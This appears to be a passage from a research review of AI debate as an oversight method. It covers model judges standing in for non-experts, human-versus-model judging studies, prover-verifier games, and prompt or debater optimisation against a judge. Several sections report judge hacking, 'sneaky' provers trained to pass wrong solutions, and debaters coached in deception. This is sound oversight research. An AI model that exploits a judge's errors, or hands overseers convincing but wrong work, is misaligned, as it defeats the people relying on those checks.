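Developers can also make a model ignorant of a subject by keeping that subject out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. In their strictest version, they removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8% of the main training data, and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had much less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge.

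The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. This ability is a weakness in a safeguard against misuse, but a debate judge needs it to learn from the transcript. A filtered model could therefore be both ignorant and teachable, and filtering fits the three requirements best of all these methods. However, filtering is untested for debate judges, and the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are about as large as Gemma 7B, which was a poor judge in 2024. Filtering out programming might also do more damage than filtering out one branch of biology, because code and technical writing make up a large part of training data.

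Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, which would let researchers start with a much stronger one. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training can usually reverse existing methods, but this matters less for a debate judge because nobody is trying to retrain it. A more serious problem is that some methods also make it harder for a model to use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of texts about the forbidden subject, helped stop models from using information in the prompt. A judge altered in this way might be unable to follow the debate. Li and colleagues leave open whether unlearning would imitate ignorance better than instructions do, and its use for a debate judge is also untested.

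Researchers can keep a judge ignorant of the answer without changing the model by asking about events after its training data ends. Li and colleagues' models averaged a Brier score of about 0.24 on such questions, close to the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Debaters could read news reports that the judge had never seen, so this would be another way of hiding evidence. The method suits strong judges, but researchers need new questions each time they move to a newer model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers' stated cutoff dates are unreliable, and recommends using events after the model's release. No debate experiment described so far has used such questions, and they would not make a judge ignorant of an established subject like programming.

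A model trained only on old texts would lack knowledge of far more. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English from before 1913 and taught it to follow instructions using only vocabulary from historical documents. They report reasonable performance on tests of language understanding. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents similar models trained on Polish from before 1918. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

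Such a model could not have learned Python from its training data, so a debater would have to explain everything, including what a computer program is. But it would also lack much of what a modern non-programmer knows, and it may be too small to judge a complicated argument. A researcher could try it as an extreme case of an ignorant judge, but this too is untested.

### Checking a simulated non-expert

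Whichever method a researcher uses, the model judge and a group of real non-experts should first answer the questions without seeing any debate. The model's accuracy should match the group's, even if the group's is below 50%. Its confidence should match too, since a judge that assigns 50% to every answer is a poor substitute for people who hold opposing views.

The judge's mistakes should also fall on the same questions as people's. Balog and Bakken's random errors show why matching the average is not enough, and *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) cautions that making a model perform worse does not make it imitate a student faithfully. The comparison requires a fair number of people, because with only 20 non-experts answering a two-option question, the share choosing each option can easily be off by 11 percentage points by chance. Comparing two separate groups of people, as Balog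 and Bakken did, shows how close a match is possible. The judge should also give the same answer when the researcher rewords the question or swaps the options.

These checks would not catch a judge that had become ignorant by losing its ability to reason. A researcher could test for this with tasks that require no specialist knowledge, such as applying an invented rule or checking whether a quoted line appears in a program. The judge should do about as well as non-expert humans, which may include making some mistakes. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive and too articulate. A model that reads every line of a transcript with equal care may be a similarly unrealistic judge.

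Researchers could adapt Do and colleagues' test to check whether the judge learns as a newcomer would. Before running full debates, they would show the judge a sound explanation of the right answer, an irrelevant explanation, or a bare claim that the other answer is wrong. A judge that moves to the right answer equally often in all three cases is relying on its own knowledge. Real non-experts would have to take the same test, because people also sometimes change their minds when simply told they are wrong.

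## Whether model judges respond to debate as people do

A model can match non-experts before a debate and still respond differently to the arguments, so researchers have to test this by showing people and models the same debates. Carro and colleagues did this in October 2026 and concluded that debate helps people correct their judgements but has mixed effects on weaker models. Their figures would also make sense if people and models respond in fairly similar ways but start with very different knowledge.

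### What to compare

Accuracy is the easiest thing to compare, but two judges can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Let b be the share of questions a judge gets right before the debates, a the share of those right answers it then abandons, and c the share of its wrong answers it corrects. Its accuracy after the debates is

b(1 − a) + (1 − b)c.

Suppose a cautious judge never abandons a right answer and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, while a changeable judge abandons 40% of its right answers and corrects 60% of its wrong ones. If both start at 50% accuracy, both finish at 60%, so either seems a good substitute for the other. On easier questions, where both start at 90%, the cautious judge finishes at 92% and the changeable one at 60%. Researchers should therefore report how often judges abandon right answers separately from how often they correct wrong ones, for both people and models.

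Researchers also need to know which debates each judge gets wrong. This takes several human verdicts on each debate, because people disagree. If each person has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular answer, two people agree on only 58% of debates. Even a model that always chose the popular answer would agree with any one person only 70% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a finding that strong model judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

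*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares how models and people rate debate speeches. The researchers measured how well human raters agreed with each other, then replaced one rater with a model and measured agreement again. Some models agreed with the remaining raters as well as a person did, and Qwen-72B agreed with them more closely. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people. A judge that lowers every speech's score equally will still pick the same winner as people, but its scores will understate how convinced people would be.

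A researcher who uses a model judge to choose between protocols needs it to rank them as people would. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, both human and model judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate when the consultant was wrong half the time. In Khan and colleagues' study, the difference was 10 points for people and 22 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the model ranked the protocols as people did but showed a difference more than twice as large. With only two protocols, though, a model that ranked them at random would agree with people half the time. A stricter test would include more protocols, including some that don't help people.

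### People judging ten scientific topics

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology that they expected most people to know little about. The topics included nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements consistent with them.

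One false general statement was that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. A related question was about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, and the false answer was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who believes the false general statement will probably choose the false answer.

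Participants recruited online chose a general statement, then a specific one, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again. Others questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate. Each person judged only one question. The researchers roughly balanced the number of people who started with the true general belief against the number who started with the false one, which let them measure movement in both directions.

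The study collected 507 human decisions across five experiments, including some in which people discussed the debate in groups. The main debate experiment had 92 judges and the consultancy experiment had 80. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests), while accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Converting the percentages back into numbers of people shows where the difference came from. Judges corrected 19 of 54 wrong answers after debate (35%) and 16 of 39 after consultancy (41%). But they abandoned only 4 of 38 right answers after debate (11%), compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy (44%). Compared with consultancy, debate mainly helped judges keep right answers. Consultancy raised confidence more, from 57.4 to 73.4, against a rise from 58.2 to 67.9 in debate, but it did not make judges more accurate.

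Debate improved accuracy more among people with a false general belief, from 20% to 44.4%, than among those with a true one, from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own. After the debate, the judges gave 53 right answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than chance.

### Models that already knew the answers

Carro and colleagues also tested eight models as judges. Without an injected belief, five proprietary models answered between 84.8% and 92.9% of questions correctly before reading any debate. The counts in this table again come from the reported percentages.

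| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3%, 57.6% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 78.9% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8%, 90.4% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, 84.8% | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, 96.0% | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
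| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, 91.3% | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |

Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at almost exactly the same rate as people. Its accuracy fell largely because it started with 162 right answers and only 28 wrong ones. If people had started at 85.3% and changed their minds at the rates in the table, they would have finished at 81.5%, and debate would have seemed to harm them too. At those rates, debate helps a group only if its initial accuracy is below about 77%. If Claude had started at 41.3%, as people did, it would have risen to 47.5% at its own rates, a smaller gain than theirs.

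This calculation is only a rough guide. A knowledgeable judge's few wrong answers are probably on unusual questions, and each model's correction rate is based on 14 to 30 verdicts. A model may also correct itself because a debater reminds it of a fact from its training data, whereas a person has to be persuaded by the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate is therefore poor evidence that it learns more from debates than people do. Still, the table gives little reason to think these models are generally worse than people at changing their minds.

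By the earlier formula, Claude knew the answer in about 134 of its 190 debates (k = 0.71), guessed right in half of the other 56, and lost at least 9% of the answers it knew. It can't have lost more than 13%, because it abandoned only 17 right answers in total. That rules out the 17% loss implied by s = 0.7, which would also have required Claude to correct at least 11 wrong guesses, when it corrected only five. The lower limit of 9% assumes that debate left Claude no worse than chance on questions it didn't know. If the false side usually won those debates, Claude may have lost fewer known answers, or none.

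Claude was the only model that the researchers also tested in consultancy. It abandoned 14% of its right answers in consultancy and 10% in debate, while people abandoned 44% in consultancy and 11% in debate. A judge that already knows the answer has less need of an opponent to expose a lying consultant. A researcher using Claude as a stand-in would have missed debate's main advantage for people.

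Three small open models started lower, between 68.2% and 74.4%, and all became less accurate after debates. Only the fall for Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. Much of the problem was the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. These models had the largest capability gap in the study, but their bias towards the side that speaks first makes them a poor test of whether debate helps across such a gap.

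### Giving models a false belief

The models could answer so many questions correctly that few began with a mistake for debate to correct, so Carro and colleagues tried to inject beliefs. The simplest method was to state the true or false general belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. For the open models, they also tried adding a persona with a religion, gender, political affiliation and other attributes.

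A third method, persona capping, altered the open models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers had each model answer questions as various characters, such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying. They subtracted the average activations for its ordinary answers from those for a character's answers, which gave a direction v associated with that character. While the model judged, they replaced its activations h in eight layers with

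h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point in the character's direction. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at a level that the character's own answers exceeded three-quarters of the time.

Persona capping had little effect by itself. When capping was meant to induce false beliefs, Llama chose the false specific statement 34.3% of the time, up from 25.6% without intervention. Capping meant to induce true beliefs made Gemma less accurate than it was without intervention. Across the three models, 58% of answers matched the intended belief with capping alone, compared with 75.6% to 79% when the prompt also stated the belief. Debate did not significantly improve any of these models under any method.

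When the prompt stated the judge's beliefs, results differed greatly between the proprietary models. After debate, the figure for judges with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 (not a significant change) and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. It rose from 17.7% to 26.8% for GPT-4o and from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash.

The counts suggest that the falls came from judges abandoning right answers rather than failing to learn from debate. Before the debates, the Claude judges with false beliefs had picked the right specific statement 26 times, and they abandoned it in 23 of those cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 28 of 33. People with false beliefs abandoned only two of nine right answers, though nine is a small number.

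The debate format may explain this. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from the general statement that matched its side, so the debate made it clearer which answer fitted the belief in the judge's prompt. A model that was only following its instructions would then choose the false answer more reliably when the prompt stated a false belief, and the correct answer more reliably when it stated a true one. GPT-5.2's accuracy with true beliefs did rise, from 86.4% to 99.5%. If so, debate helped the models play their assigned roles, and their accuracy is weak evidence of whether arguments can change a belief.

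The prompts may have encouraged this. They told the model to respond authentically from its assigned perspective and not to rely on general knowledge, but also allowed it to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that how models handled these competing instructions may explain some of the mixed results.

The beliefs injected through the models' prompts were also more rigid than people's. Before the debates, people's specific answers matched their general belief 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models given a belief in the prompt. In another experiment, one person and two models with opposite injected beliefs read a debate and discussed it. The difference in accuracy between judges with true and false beliefs was 27 to 32 points for people and 62 to 66 for models.

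People became more confident after a debate, while models with injected beliefs became less confident, even in groups whose accuracy improved. When Carro and colleagues kept only human verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74%. In the group experiments, models with false beliefs were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so the same filter would work badly for them.

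### How far the conclusion holds

Carro and colleagues have reasonably good evidence that debate improved people's answers, but weaker evidence that models respond differently. People began with accuracy below 50% and the proprietary models above 84%, so the same tendency to change answers could raise people's accuracy and lower the models'. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Khan and colleagues' earlier results support this, since people and GPT-4 Turbo gained equally from debates about stories they hadn't read.

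The capability gap was also small for some judges. Carro and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater because it did better than the judges on general benchmarks, but they did not measure how many of the 100 questions it could answer on its own. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash may have known as much about these topics as it did. Even so, GPT-5.2 improved significantly without an injected belief (p = 0.044), so the results do not show that model judges in general fail to benefit.

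Models with personas outperformed people in Rahman and colleagues' earlier study, but models with injected beliefs ended up about as accurate as people in Carro and colleagues' study. Carro and colleagues think the results may differ because their injected beliefs overrode the models' knowledge to a different extent. If so, the strength of an injected belief could determine whether a model judge seems to benefit from debate, and researchers would have to match that strength to the strength of real people's beliefs before relying on the result.

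The study also can't show whether people and models miss the same questions, because 92 people judged 100 questions and gave less than one verdict per question on average. Domain experts did not check the statements either. An informed judge might dispute one general statement marked as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. Doubtful items like this could make a knowledgeable model look wrong for reasons that would not affect most people.

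A developer looking for a supervisor judge would read the results differently, because all five proprietary models were still far more accurate than people after debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 was most accurate when it saw no debate.

### Training a judge on human verdicts

Researchers can train a model to predict verdicts that people have given, instead of telling it how a non-expert thinks. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. After their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they were working on training model judges to be better proxies for human ones. They wanted to run experiments faster, and still expected people to judge debates when aligning a real system. They could imagine using models for that too, but only after much more validation.

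One objection is that this method will fail once AI systems are too advanced for people to judge accurately, because there will be no good verdicts to learn from. Debate's supporters would reply that people only need to judge the debate accurately, not answer the question themselves. If they can't do that, debate with human judges fails too, and an accurate imitation of those judges should reveal the failure.

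Researchers can train a model on one verdict from each of many debates, since individual disagreements average out. To test the model, they need verdicts from several people on the same debate, so that they can compare its prediction with the share of people who chose each answer. Testing 100 debates with 25 people each would take 2,500 verdicts, roughly five times as many as Carro and colleagues collected.

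The test debates should also cover topics and debaters that were not in the training data. Otherwise the model might learn that people distrust a certain style of writing without learning which arguments persuade them. The training data should include people's answers from before the debate as well as their final verdicts. A model trained only on final verdicts could learn which answers people tend to believe anyway and predict many verdicts without using the debate. To test for this, a researcher could swap one side's arguments for weaker ones and check whether the model's predictions change as much as people's verdicts do.

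### Text that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested whether text that a small model can check is also easy for people to check. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct. In their main example, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover.

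The ideal, which real models can only approximate, has two parts. Completeness means that a helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write.

The researchers trained the models in rounds, starting with the verifier, which learned from correct and incorrect solutions labeled using known answers. They then trained the prover in two roles, helpful and sneaky. The helpful prover earned more reward when a correct solution convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover earned more when an incorrect solution did. The next verifier learned from these new solutions, including the deceptive ones, so it became harder to fool.

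For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover solely to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at checking them.

As the helpful prover was trained with a verifier over successive rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at checking its solutions. In the main test, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements. By the end, the prover's solutions were about as easy to check as they had been before any of this training. The prover was also much more accurate than before, though still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers.

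The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot as the verifier improved, but this evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 contractors who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have made them better at finding errors, so it can't explain why they got worse, but fatigue might.

The same pilot included solutions from a prover that the researchers rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. Over several rounds the verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. Training a prover to convince a small model may therefore help people only when the training also rewards correct answers. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable and led to poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and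 it led to solutions that were hard to read.

These results suggest that small models and hurried people struggle with some of the same features of a text, which is encouraging for the use of models as stand-in judges. But each judge saw one solution at a time with no opponent to criticise it, as in consultancy, and the contractors lacked time rather than knowledge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes checks that pass a false claim even when carried out correctly from checks that a person carries out wrongly. Someone with 45 seconds to read a school mathematics problem will mostly err by carrying out the check wrongly. A non-expert judging a debate about surgery may read every line correctly and still not know what to check, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether small models share that difficulty.

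## Choosing prompts and arguments by a model judge's verdict

With a model judge, researchers can quickly compare dozens of wordings of the debaters' prompts. But they will also keep a wording that wins because it happens to exploit one of the judge's weaknesses.

### The prompt-revision loop

The researcher writes a prompt for the debaters, generates debates on a fixed set of questions, and has the judge decide them. The researcher then compares the results with those of the previous prompt and reads some transcripts before revising. The judge has to stay the same, or nobody can tell whether the debaters improved or the judge changed. Debaters using each prompt also have to defend both answers to every question. Otherwise one prompt might win only because its debaters had the easier side more often.

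Khan and colleagues chose debater prompts for the QuALITY stories by running small tournaments between four versions of a prompt on 291 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The most useful addition was a private space where the debater could plan before writing. Claude 2.1 also did better after a message in which it repeated the answer it had to defend. Changes that helped Claude did not always help GPT-4 Turbo as a debater, so the researchers began testing revisions on both.

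They had to revise the judge's prompt too. With their first version, the judge believed invented quotations as readily as genuine ones. They saw this when they relabelled one side's verified quotations as "unverified" in finished transcripts and the judge's accuracy didn't change. After they rewrote the instructions, the same relabelling did change its accuracy.

### What to look at besides accuracy

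Khan and colleagues advise against choosing debater prompts by the judge's accuracy. A better prompt makes both debaters more persuasive, so accuracy may not change. Accuracy also rises when the debater arguing for the wrong answer concedes. If that debater always conceded, the judge would always be right, but the method would be useless on questions where the debater can't identify the wrong answer.

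When Khan and colleagues gave the incorrect side its own tips on deception, judge accuracy improved, mostly because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. In consultancy, rewording a small part of the prompt caused concessions on another 3% of questions. The NYU group had similar trouble with refusals. Because of these concessions, Khan and colleagues chose debater prompts by Elo score, which falls when a debater concedes.

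A researcher should also check whether the incorrect side ever wins. If it never does, the honest arguments may be very good, the judge may already know the answers, or the liar may be conceding. Measuring blind accuracy and reading the transcripts help distinguish these explanations. A small test can't show that the incorrect side never wins, since 40 debates without a win are compatible with a true win rate of about 7%.

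Style can also reveal which debater is wrong. When Khan and colleagues let debaters revise their statements after criticism, the incorrect debater was more likely to mention the critique, so they rejected statements containing the word "critique". To look for less obvious signs, a researcher could take statements from different debates, remove the questions, and ask a judge without access to the stories which statements defended a false answer. If the judge does clearly better than chance, the debaters' style is probably revealing which side is wrong.

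### How many debates a comparison needs

Suppose a new prompt raises s, the judge's accuracy on questions it can't answer alone, from 0.7 to 0.8. In the earlier formula, accuracy after the debate is k + (1 − k)s, where k is the share of questions the judge can answer alone. With k = 0.9, accuracy rises by 1 point, from 97% to 98%. With k = 0.1, it rises by 9 points, from 73% to 82%.

Small differences take many debates to detect. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the number of debates needed for each prompt is roughly

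n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the two judges, this gives

- k = 0.9: 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 3,820 debates per prompt
- k = 0.1: 7.84 × (0.1971 + 0.1476) / 0.09² ≈ 330 debates per prompt.

The calculation assumes that each prompt has its own random sample of questions, that the debates are independent, and that no debate leads the judge to a wrong answer on a question it can answer correctly without the debate. With 40 debates per prompt, the smallest increase that the judge with k = 0.1 could reliably detect is from 73% to about 95%.

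Running both prompts on the same questions is more efficient, because the judge gives the same verdict under both prompts on questions it knows, and these cancel in the comparison. If its verdicts on the other questions are unrelated across the two prompts, the comparison needs about 300 questions that the judge can't answer. Finding them takes about 330 questions when the judge knows 10% of the answers (k = 0.1) and about 3,000 when it knows 90% (k = 0.9).

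The problem remains when debaters using the two prompts argue against each other. On a question the judge can already answer, each prompt wins only the one debate of the two in which it is assigned the right answer. If the better prompt wins 60% of the debates on other questions, its overall win rate is 59% when k, the share of questions the judge can already answer, is 0.1, but only 51% when k is 0.9.

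Testing many prompts can also make luck look like improvement. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, with a true accuracy of 73%, and each is tested on 100 debates. The highest score will typically be about 80%. A researcher who keeps that prompt will wrongly think the loop has raised accuracy by 7 points.

### Best-of-N as selection by the judge

Best-of-N applies the same selection to single arguments by keeping the most convincing of several drafts. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo normally both selected the drafts and judged the debates. It judged less accurately when GPT-4-Base selected the drafts instead, so some of the benefit of best-of-N came from fitting arguments to one judge's preferences. But stronger debaters also made two other judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, more accurate, so this fit didn't explain the whole benefit. Kenton and colleagues found that more persuasive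 debaters raised accuracy only marginally across their tasks.

### The 2026 self-play study

In 2026, a team at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to study how debate would affect the model being trained. They measured whether the winning solutions were correct, rather than whether the judge's verdicts were. They regard this as a low-resource way to test a protocol before a full training run.

Their main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. They also tried two other debaters and two other judges. The 28 questions came from competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. They chose questions that Sonnet got right more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time, which left room to improve.

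For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question. The judge then gave a probability that a solution was correct after seeing the solution alone, with a critique, or with a critique and a rebuttal.

With all the scores in hand, the team could calculate the effect of selection without generating anything more. If n solutions are drawn at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, the chance that the solution ranked r from the bottom wins is

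(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no drawn solution ranks above r, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below r. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's top-ranked solution is selected 18% of the time, and one of its top five is selected 65% of the time. The team could strengthen the critic in the same way by favouring critiques that lowered the judge's score.

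Selecting solutions by the judge's unaided score raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming questions, the selected solutions convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. This is judge hacking, or winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors. Adding a critique reduced it on the programming questions and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and grid puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it made the judge more favourable while fewer of the chosen proofs were correct.

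The extra text did not fully explain this. When Sonnet got a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal, debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, though extra thinking did better on Lean. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had found no measurable benefit from rebuttals, but it measured verdicts on given solutions. Here, the judge's scores determined which of 50 solutions was chosen.

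A follow-up to the Arcadia Alignment study found that picking the most damaging critique added little in most settings and made no clear difference overall, while averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. The team warns that its questions may have been too easy, or its selection too weak, for a better critic to matter.

A critique can persuade a judge even when its reasoning is wrong, as one example shows. A program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1) for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree with N branches of length M. A weak critique found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique tried two branches of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and claimed the true answer was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula is indeed wrong, but the true answer is 5, because the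 walk takes one step to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict because of a faulty calculation, and a similar calculation might have convinced it that a correct program was wrong.

The main judge had to answer with a single word, but letting it reason on the programming questions improved the results without a critic and changed little else. The study also didn't vary the debaters' prompts, and best-of-N can't show whether a model would learn one trick that works on every question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that an opponent also reduces judge hacking in reinforcement learning. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, stronger selection against a fixed judge made consultancy less accurate and left debate's accuracy about the same.

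### Overfitting to one judge

Prompts can overfit to a judge just as arguments can. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated loop in which an optimiser found keywords that the judge was sensitive to. The measured score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the output imitated that wording, not because it became more precise. Nothing in the scores distinguished this from a real improvement. The researchers tried to repair their judges, but one tuning process fitted its ten cases instead of human judgement in general. Six rounds of revisions to another judge, tested on 54 expert-labelled code repositories, also failed.

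Researchers can check a model judge's verdict with a second judge from another model family. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) did this for ten prompts from each of two optimisation methods, both guided by a Llama model. Judges from other families scored the same outputs again, and the better method stayed ahead under every judge. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts tuned for a lenient judge worked better with a strict judge than prompts tuned for a strict judge did with a lenient one.

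The Llama experiment gave its judges reference answers, which a debate judge doesn't have. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested judges without them and found that judges from different model families often accept the same mistakes. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. The share of programs it approved exceeded the share that passed the tests by 20 percentage points for a single program and by 59 points when it picked the one it judged best of 16. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger Qwen judge reading the same programs still had a gap of 38 points.

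In a separate check on single programs, a panel of three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. On school mathematics, after training had made wrong answers more convincing, a panel from three families still accepted 55% of them. Zhou attributes this to the judges all responding to how plausible an answer looks. A second judge's rejection of the winning arguments shows that something is wrong, but its approval is much weaker evidence that the arguments are sound.

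Zhou found that a better remedy was to make the judge write its own answer before assessing the one it was shown. This reduced the larger judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but widened the small judge's from 59 to 64, because its own answers were mostly wrong. A supervisor judge that can solve the task could use this method, but a stand-in for a non-expert can't, because it is supposed to lack the knowledge the method requires. Zhou did not test debate, where an opponent might expose the error instead.

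### New questions and human checks

Testing the winning prompt on held-out questions, which played no part in choosing it, corrects for the luck described above. Khan and colleagues used a separate set of 400 questions for this. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), researchers evolved debate prompts on QuALITY and rewarded them either for persuading the judge or for reaching the truth. The gap between training and test results was up to 13.94% smaller for prompts rewarded for persuasion than for those rewarded for truth, and their test accuracy was at least as high. This supports choosing prompts by win rate, although 13.94% is the most favourable result. But held-out questions can't expose a weakness in the judge, because a trick that fools it on old questions will probably fool it on new ones too.

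*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) combined all three remedies in a setting other than debate. On 12 held-out tasks, the optimised prompt raised scores by 0.069 with judges from the original family and by 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain was not just a preference of the original judges. One of the researchers labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the verdicts. Claude agreed with these labels on 91.1% of relevance decisions and 80% of factual support decisions. With so few labels, the 80% figure has a margin of error of more than 11 points, and one person's labels can't show how much people disagree.

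Khan and colleagues did much more checking with human judges, running seven smaller experiments over five weeks, including one on a prompt meant to make the debaters engage more with each other. They also found a sign that people and models rank debaters differently. Model judges rated one weaker debater 139 Elo points above another, a gap that implies winning about 69% of matches between them, yet human judges had very similar accuracy with both. This evidence is indirect because it compares accuracy in separate debates instead of results from matches between the two.

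Each human check also uses up questions, because people can't judge the same story twice, and Khan and colleagues had only 200 usable ones. By the calculation above, a check of that size couldn't reliably confirm a 9-point improvement if each debate got one verdict. It can still reveal a prompt that persuades the model judge but not people, especially if the researcher concentrates on debates where the old and new prompts led to different verdicts or two model judges disagreed. That selection can miss mistakes that both model judges make, so the researcher also needs some debates chosen at random.

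## Training debaters on a model judge's verdicts

Best-of-N can only pick from arguments that a model already produces, but training changes the model itself. After enough training, a debater may rely on a trick that it would almost never have used at the start. A judge that looks reliable in a few hundred test debates may therefore fail once a model has trained on its verdicts.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

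*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters. The questions were about stories the judge could not see. A fine-tuned version of Claude 2 wrote an argument for answer A and then, without seeing it, another for answer B. The judge model read both and had to reply "A" or "B".

A language model gives each candidate for the next word a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. Anthropic's researchers set the reward for each argument to the judge's logit for the answer it supported minus the judge's logit for the other answer.

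Suppose the judge's logits are 2.0 for A and 0.6 for B. The argument for A earns 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the argument for B earns −1.4. If we count only these two answers, the judge's probability for A is

e^1.4 / (1 + e^1.4) ≈ 0.80.

The training algorithm then makes arguments like the first more likely and arguments like the second less likely. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if B is correct, the model still receives 1.4 for defending A and is trained on the judge's mistake.

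The logit reward keeps growing when the judge is already nearly certain. Raising the judge's confidence from 80% to 95% adds about 1.6, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds about as much again. A reward equal to the probability itself would rise by 0.15 for the first change and 0.04 for the second. Arnesen and colleagues later tried both rewards. Debaters trained on the logit did slightly worse, winning 42% of their debates against debaters trained on the probability.

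### A judge trained alongside the debaters

Anthropic's researchers trained the judge during the same run, using 1,586 questions with known answers. The judge learned to predict the correct answer from the question, the options and the two arguments. The researchers also trained a blind judge on the same questions and answers without showing it any arguments. They then tested both judges on 500 new questions.

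| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
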